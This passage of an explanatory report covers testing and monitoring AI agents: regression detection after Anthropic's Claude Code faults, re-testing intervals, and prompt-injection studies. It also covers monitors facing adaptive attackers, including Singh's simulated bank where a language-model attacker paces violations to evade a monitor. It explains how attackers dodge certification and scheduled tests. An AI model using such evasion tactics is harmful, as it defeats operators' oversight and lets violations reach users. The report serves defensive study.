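| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Not published |
| Limits on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Not published |

The end dates are less exact than the start dates. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's Bedrock until 18 September. The public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident resolved on 17 September.

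Both times, users noticed the regressions before Anthropic did. In 2025, they began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared.

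Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the deletion bug from most of the sessions in which staff might have seen it. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic found the harm they caused only after removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

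After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. After the 2026 faults, it committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable, and said that more of its staff would use the public version.

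### How many tasks reveal a three-point fall

An evaluation can miss a real decline because it has too few tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and a fault lowers this to 77%. The number of tasks needed before and after the change is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With 0.80 and 0.77, n is about 2,900.

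| Fall in success rate | Tasks needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,900 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

With 500 tasks on each side, a test would detect the three-point fall only about 21% of the time, so an operator who found no significant difference would learn very little about whether quality had fallen.

Rerunning the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because a task with the same result both times adds nothing to the difference. The operator needs roughly 7.84 × c ÷ d² tasks, where c is the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction and d is the fall in the success rate. If 5% of tasks go from success to failure and 2% go from failure to success, the fall is again three points and c is 7%, so about 610 tasks are enough.

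The saving depends on how consistent the agent is. If it had the same 80% chance of success on every task and each attempt were independent, about 34% of results would change between the two rounds, and the operator would still need 2,900 tasks. Running a small pilot twice on an unchanged agent would show how much its results vary by chance.

Anthropic doesn't state how many tasks it used to measure the 3% drop, or whether the 3% means percentage points. If the company ran 20 evaluations at the 5% significance level, at least one would probably show a difference by chance. However, the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

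### Faults that affect one request in a hundred

An average score, even a very precise one, would barely have shown the misrouting of August 2025. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 80% to 50% on the requests it affects and has no effect on the rest.

| Share of requests affected | Average success rate | Tasks needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | About 280,000 |
| 16% | 75.2% | About 1,200 |
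| 100% | 50% | About 36 |

A fault affecting 1% of requests would lower the average only from 80% to 79.2%, even if every affected request failed. Detecting that drop would take about 40,000 tasks on each side of the comparison.

Individual users could still have been badly affected. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. After one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Some users would therefore have seen a run of poor answers while most saw nothing wrong, which helps explain why the complaints seemed contradictory.

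Testing each group of servers separately could help, based on the last row of the table. A tester who sent 36 tasks directly to the wrong servers and 36 to the right ones would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50%. Gradual releases help for the same reason. If a company gives a new version to 1% of users and compares their results with everyone else's, a fault in that version affects all of one group's results instead of 1% of the results in an overall average.

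Counting a specific symptom can also work much better than scoring answers. Models that are working properly almost never put Thai words into an English reply. If a fault caused this in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a program that searched 3,000 answers for unexpected characters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process. It would catch a repeat of that fault, but it wouldn't detect that an agent had become forgetful.

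### From tolerable violations to an interval

As with the quarterly permission audits described earlier, a fault that begins at a random time runs for about 45 days on average if quarterly tests always detect it. Tests with less than perfect power take longer. If each test independently has a chance p of detecting the fault, then

average delay = interval × (1/p − 1/2)

Quarterly tests with 80% power take an average of 68 days to detect a regression. With the 21% power of the 500-task evaluation, they take more than a year. An operator who can't run more tasks per test could test more often and combine the results in a cumulative-sum chart. Judging each weekly test separately at the 5% level would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, compared with one every five years for quarterly tests.

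These averages assume that a fault lasts until a test finds it. Anthropic's faults ended after 4 to 34 days because users complained and engineers investigated. A customer who tested quarterly would, on average, have run a test during only about one of the six faults. A customer who tested weekly would have run one during at least five, but the test would still have needed enough tasks to detect them.

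For violations, an operator can start from the harm it will accept and work backwards to the interval:

longest interval = (tolerable extra violations ÷ extra violations per day) − days needed to run the test and respond

In the worked example, agents commit 10 violations a day. Suppose a bad update doubles this to 20, the company will accept at most 100 extra violations, and it needs two days to test and respond. The company then has to test at least every eight days. With quarterly tests, the update would cause about 475 extra violations on average before anyone reversed it. If the company could accept only five extra violations, no schedule would be frequent enough, and it would have to test the update before release or limit what its agents could do.

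This formula holds only if the test detects the change, which is hard when violations are rare. Detecting a rise from 1 violation per 10,000 runs to 2 would take about 235,000 ordinary runs before the update and as many after it. An operator can reduce that number by writing tasks that tempt the agent to break its rules, such as one where the quickest solution needs a file the agent has no permission to read. If the agent breaks its rules on 10% of such tasks before an update and 20% after it, about 200 runs before and 200 after are enough. But violations on these tasks may not rise in proportion to violations in ordinary work.

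### Tests on a date and tests after a change

Anthropic's own changes caused all six faults, so a good test after each change could have caught them within hours or days. This supports using event triggers, which are rules that require a new test whenever something important changes. *Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), lists suitable events. AIUC publishes a certification standard for AI agents and wrote the response for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

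| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | The full set of tasks, and the monitor |
| Instructions | The operator limits the length of answers | Task success, one change at a time |
| Tools | The agent gains access to email | Attempts to send data to outside addresses |
| Permissions | The payment limit rises from $500 to $5,000 | Tempting tasks near the new limit |
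| Monitoring | The operator raises the monitor's threshold | Recall and the false-positive rate |

The kinds of change come from AIUC, but the examples and tests are illustrative. AIUC also includes changes to data, the hosting environment, and the number or type of customers. It prefers a targeted test to a full one when the operator can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

Anthropic's experience shows two weaknesses in tests triggered by events. The test may be too narrow, as with the length limits, which passed weeks of checks before release. Someone also has to recognise the event as important. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change because the change seemed routine. A test on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone making that connection, so an operator needs both scheduled and event-triggered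 tests.

Some schemes set a fixed interval for re-testing. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by a consultancy that sells help with AI compliance. The experts look for harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's intended scope, other high-risk outputs, invented information, and tool calls that exceed the agent's authority. A certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the organisation keeps up the quarterly tests. Organisations must also run internal tests before deploying any change that requires formal approval.

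AIUC-1 sets a much more specific interval than "regularly", but the requirements that CompliancePoint lists don't specify a number of tasks or a pass mark. Two certified companies could test equally often and have very different chances of finding a fault. A company that ran 50 tasks per quarter would have about a 6% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm.

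The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security standards, sets a longer interval for AI applications. Its auditing guidelines call for independent audits at least every 12 months, and after significant changes.

### Testing whether a provider has changed a model

Event triggers are harder to use for customers who rent a model, because they may not know when the provider changes something. They can look for a change with a two-sample test, which compares two sets of answers to check whether both could have come from the same source.

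1. When approving the model, choose prompts with several plausible short answers. Send each prompt many times and save the answers.
2. Later, send the same prompts again with the same settings.
3. Measure the difference between the old and new answers, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier, using a kernel designed for text.
4. Compare this difference with those that arise when the old and new answers are mixed and split at random. If it is larger than 95% of them, the source has probably changed.

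Suppose a customer asks a model to name a colour. The five saved answers are all "blue" and the five new ones are all "green". There are 252 ways to split ten answers into two groups of five, and only two of them separate the colours completely. If nothing had changed, the probability of a complete separation would be 0.8%.

Real changes are usually subtler, but the test is still inexpensive to run. If the share of "blue" fell from 70% to 60%, about 350 one-word answers on each side would detect the change with 80% power. Nobody has to judge whether the answers are correct, and the customer can combine many prompts. To check every day, the customer can use an anytime-valid version of the test.

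A positive result shows only that the answers have changed, and they may not be worse. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic warned that its corrected method of choosing words might slightly alter which words the model considers. A sensitive test might therefore flag the repair as well as the fault. The customer would still need to rerun its own tasks to find out whether the change mattered.

The test can also miss changes that matter. If the provider misroutes 1% of requests, only about 1% of the new answers will differ, so the dilution described above also applies. The customer also has to test the product it uses. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code but not Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model, so a test through the API would have missed them however many prompts it used.

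Logs from ordinary work are another source of evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before changing code to editing first. The symptoms she described closely match those in Anthropic's account, although the company didn't confirm every claim. Logs show how the product behaves in real use, but you can't tell from them whether the agent or the work changed, as you could with a fixed set of prompts.

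### When the true outcome arrives late

Frequent tests on live work are of limited use if nobody knows for weeks whether the agent was right. A company may not learn that an agent paid a false invoice until it reconciles its accounts. If outcomes take 60 days to arrive and the company reviews them monthly, it will discover a new fault after about 75 days on average (60 days for the outcome, then about 15 until the next review). Weekly reviews would reduce this only to about 63 days. Paying experts to judge a random sample of recent cases could save far more time, because it removes most of the 60-day wait.

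Late outcomes can also make recent work look better than it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors every month, and customers report 40 of them within 30 days and 90 within 90 days. A chart of reported errors by the month they were made would show a steep drop in the latest months, even though the agent was making as many errors as before. The company should compare each month at the same age, for example by counting only the errors reported within 30 days of the agent's decision. This works as long as customers keep reporting at the same speed.

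Operators often watch signals they can measure without knowing outcomes, such as changes in inputs or in the model's confidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such signals on about 590,000 card transactions with a simple fraud-detection model. The data covered six 30-day periods, one used as a baseline and five for monitoring. Solozobov changed the data in three ways and combined the signals into one score.

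| Change introduced | Periods in which the score revealed it |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three input features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to inputs, and some outcomes switched | 5 of 5 |
| Some fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The zero was inevitable, because signals that don't use outcomes can't detect a change in outcomes alone, but the danger is real. If a supplier's bank details became fraudulent but its invoices looked the same, an agent could keep approving them with the same confidence, and all these signals would stay normal.

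The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The added noise pushed one drift measure to more than 50 times its alarm level. Solozobov also counted a change as detected when the score differed from that of an unaltered copy of the same period. An operator has no such copy, so these results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm in use.

Solozobov tentatively suggests checking true outcomes at intervals shorter than about 30 days. That figure depends on the assumption that evidence loses about 2% of its freshness each day, and a slower decay would give a longer interval. Solozobov acknowledges that other fields would need their own calibration. For an agent, an interval based on how many violations the operator can tolerate is easier to defend, because the operator can explain where each number came from.

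### Re-testing the monitor

A monitor's recall needs retesting as much as the agent's performance does. Recall can fall when the operator changes the monitor. OpenAI's difficulty in reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning suggests that it can also fall when the agent gets a new model. In the worked example, a fall in recall from 90% to 45% would raise the number of missed violations from 1 a day to 5.5. If tests always detected the fall, the operator would miss on average about 205 extra violations before finding out with quarterly tests, and about 32 with fortnightly tests.

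Detecting such a large fall takes few cases. If the operator planted 20 violations and investigated whenever the monitor flagged 14 or fewer, the operator would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 99% chance of noticing the fall. Distinguishing 90% recall from 80% takes about 200 cases in each of the two samples being compared, so an operator might run the small test every fortnight and the larger one after each change of model.

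Past failures are a good source of test cases. Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug isn't enough to estimate either model's recall, but a company that saved every fault it discovered would gradually build a useful test set. It would need to withhold some cases from the people who tune the monitor, because otherwise a rising score might only mean that the monitor had been tuned to those particular cases.

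## Monitoring against an attacker who adapts: what a statistical guarantee still covers

An attacker can try something, see whether the monitor blocks it, and try something else. The violations that reach the monitor are then no longer a sample of the kinds the operator tested, so the measured recall and its confidence interval may not hold. Last month's recall is a reasonable guide to this month's when the violations come from software bugs, because bugs don't change in response to a monitor.

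### Why measured recall doesn't carry over

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of ten kinds of violation, and a monitor catches 95% of nine kinds and 20% of the tenth. Its measured recall is 87.5%, but if an attacker discovers the tenth kind and uses only that, the monitor will catch just 20% of the attacker's violations. The operator needs to know the lowest recall on any kind of violation an attacker can find, but no test set includes the kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

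NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a similar effect with prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes its tests on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

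That model is old, but later studies found the same weakness in defences built to stop such attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%, although for most the rate was originally reported as near zero. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the attacks that an automated attacker revised after seeing the results.

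Newer models can still be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, and a persistent attacker may need only one success. However, the models differed sharply in how vulnerable they were, and the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attack works.

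Operators can get a more realistic figure by letting testers adapt their attacks to the monitor. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) takes this approach because tests with fixed attacks tend to overestimate security. The result still covers only the attacks those testers found in the time they had.

### What a certificate can't rule out

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) calculates how much harm an attacker can do after an agent has passed its tests. In the paper's scenario, an evaluator watches the agent work and certifies it once there is enough evidence that its violation rate is low. After that, nobody inspects its work or withdraws the certificate. An attacker with some influence over the agent waits until it is certified, then starts causing violations. Singh compares this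 to the devices that made some cars run cleanly only during emissions tests.

While the attacker is inactive, the agent behaves exactly like a harmless one, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. On average, the attacker then causes

extra violations = uninspected tasks × increase in violation rate × chance that a harmless agent is certified

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks after certification, an attacker can raise the agent's violation rate from 0% to 50%, and the evaluator certifies 95% of harmless agents. The attacker would cause 475 extra violations on average (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.95). This result doesn't depend on the length of the test or the choice of statistics. A stricter test can reduce the harm only if it also certifies fewer harmless agents.

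In a simulated bank, Singh continued each of 48 certified runs twice with the same four tasks, once with an attack and once without. The agent committed 96 violations in 192 tasks under attack and none in 191 without it (one task timed out).

The theorem's conditions are demanding, because the attacker must leave no trace during the test, know when certification has happened and keep its access afterwards. Singh relaxed the second condition by having a language model play the attacker with a certification signal that was right only 80% of the time. The model caused 2.07 violations in the eight tasks after certification, compared with 1.41 when the signal was meaningless. But some tasks had no usable result, and counting all of them against the finding shrinks the difference to 0.28, which could be due to chance.

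Repeated tests have the same weakness if the attacker can recognise them. An attacker who knew the dates of a quarterly test could pause for each one. Unannounced tests are harder to avoid. If an attack lasts nine days in a 90-day quarter and the operator tests at ten random moments, all ten tests miss the attack about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

### A limit on the total number of violations

Singh also has a positive result for operators who keep monitoring the agent. The operator chooses a reference rate, such as violations in 5% of tasks, and checks every task. The monitor keeps an anytime-valid measure of the evidence that the true rate is above the reference, much as E-valuator does for a single run, and permanently stops the agent when that evidence reaches 20. If the agent's own violation rate never exceeds the reference, the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most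 5%.

Whether a monitor detects an adaptive attacker depends partly on how it measures evidence. A simple monitor might compare the agreed violation rate of 5% with one higher rate, such as 50%. Each violation then multiplies the evidence by 10 (0.5 ÷ 0.05), and each clean task multiplies it by about 0.53 (0.5 ÷ 0.95). An attacker who causes one violation in every five tasks never pushes the evidence above 10, and can continue indefinitely at four times the agreed rate.

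Singh's preferred monitor averages the evidence over many possible rates above 5%, which statisticians call a mixture. This closes the loophole and limits the total number of violations, even if the attacker knows the rule and can see the current evidence:

violations above the agreed level ≤ √(½ × H × (ln(H ÷ α) + (1 − p) ÷ 4p)) + 1

H is the planned number of tasks (at least eight), p is the reference rate, and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. When p and α are both 5%, the limit is as follows.

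| Planned tasks | Violations at the agreed rate | Most allowed above that | Excess per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 87 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 292 | 2.9% |

The excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the limit becomes more useful in long deployments. But if the agent never breaks a rule by itself, an attacker can also use up the agreed allowance of 500 violations in 10,000 tasks.

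For rare violations, the formula is far too loose. With the worked example's 100,000 runs a day and a reference rate of 1 in 10,000, it would allow about 11,000 extra violations in one day. But a calculation directly from the monitor's rule shows that it would stop the agents by about the 30th violation, provided that someone had observed all 30.

### Forty-eight simulated deployments

Singh tested both monitors in the simulated bank, in 48 matched deployments of 24 tasks each. Before every task, a language model playing the attacker decided whether to attack. It had access to the monitor's exact rule and current evidence. About half of its attacks succeeded.

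| | Violations per deployment | Deployments stopped | Tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no monitor | 12.00 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 |
| Attack, single-rate monitor | 4.71 | 38 of 48 | 16.69 |
| Attack, mixture monitor | 3.81 | 45 of 48 | 12.21 |
| No attack, both monitors | 0 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 |

Much of the 68% fall in violations, from 12.00 to 3.81, came from the attacker doing fewer tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have contained about 6.1 violations. Roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided are therefore due to stopping early, and the rest to the attacker's greater caution. Stopping every agent after eight tasks would have produced a similar total, but would also have stopped harmless agents.

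The absence of false alarms is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. By the rule of three, no alarms in 48 deployments is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, neither monitor could have raised a false alarm, because the monitors' measure of evidence rises only after a violation and the agent committed none in the 1,152 tasks without an attack. For an agent that sometimes breaks rules by mistake, the operator has to rely on the theoretical 5% limit on false alarms, which no longer holds if an update or harder tasks push the agent's ordinary violation rate above the reference.

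The square-root limit doesn't explain the fall in violations either, because over 24 tasks it allows more violations than the attacker caused with no monitor. Singh separately calculated that the best possible attacker would average 5.62 violations against the mixture monitor, almost 50% more than the language model caused.

Shorter deployments benefit less. When Singh replayed recorded attacks lasting four tasks, the mixture monitor reduced violations only from 2.00 to 1.56. Singh concludes that short deployments "cannot rely on statistical monitoring alone". Singh has not released the code or data, so others can't yet verify these results.

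The biggest difference from real use is that a program checked the simulated accounts after every task and found every violation. If an attacker finds a kind of violation that a real operator's monitor always misses, the count of detected violations stays at zero and the agent is never stopped.

### Whether permissions or monitors should carry the weight

One response is to treat statistical monitoring as a weak basis for security and rely on permissions instead. David C argues for this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He says prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He therefore wants ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides. One rule he recommends is that an agent should have only the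 privileges of the person whose material it is reading. For example, an agent couldn't make a payment while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger isn't allowed to make one.

This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so a new attack helps the attacker only if it also gets around the permissions. The Five Eyes agencies' preference for containment rests on similar reasoning. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), adding only an operating-system sandbox cut attack success from 30.8% to 7.7%, although the full benchmark relied partly on a model of the sandbox's behaviour. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However,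 keeping known secrets out of replies is a narrow task, and such a check is arguably a monitor that blocks automatically.

Permissions could also have prevented the violations in Singh's test of certified agents. Of the 96 violations, 61 were password changes, which an agent without permission to change passwords could not have made. The other 35 were transfers to the attacker's account, which a list of approved payees would have blocked. A statistical monitor can raise an alarm only after violations occur, and an attacker who expects to be stopped soon will start with the most damaging one. Singh accepts that when even the first violation is irreversible, detection can't replace a limit on the action.

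Defenders of monitoring can reply that an attacker can misuse even the permissions an agent needs to do its job. If Alder's agents can pay approved suppliers, they can pay a false invoice from one of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that agents must be restricted to the permissions they need, but notes that fine-grained permissions don't suit some agents, especially those that operate a computer, browser or phone. The users who set such an agent's tasks may also have no security expertise.

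Monitoring can also catch attackers while they are still experimenting. David C recommends logging and responding to failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of flagging each failed attempt, an attacker who fails 20 times has about a 99% chance of being flagged at least once.

But a flag limits the damage only if it triggers a response. Singh's monitor stopped the agent before its next task. If staff had let the agent carry out ten more tasks while they investigated, the attacker could have caused about five more violations, more than doubling the total. The drawback of automatic shutdown is that an attacker who can set off alarms can also disable a useful agent. The shutdown doesn't have to be permanent, though. OpenAI later restored limited access to the long-running model it had paused.

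The case for putting permissions first is stronger, because they can limit the damage from an attack that nobody detects. Monitoring is most useful for the harm that remains possible within those permissions. If an agent can pay at most $500 at a time and a monitor stops it after four false payments, the loss is at most $2,000. The losses would continue without the monitor, and the first false payment could empty the account if there were no payment limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly suggests combining early warnings with outright blocking of severe violations, but found no study that compared the two approaches on the same tasks.
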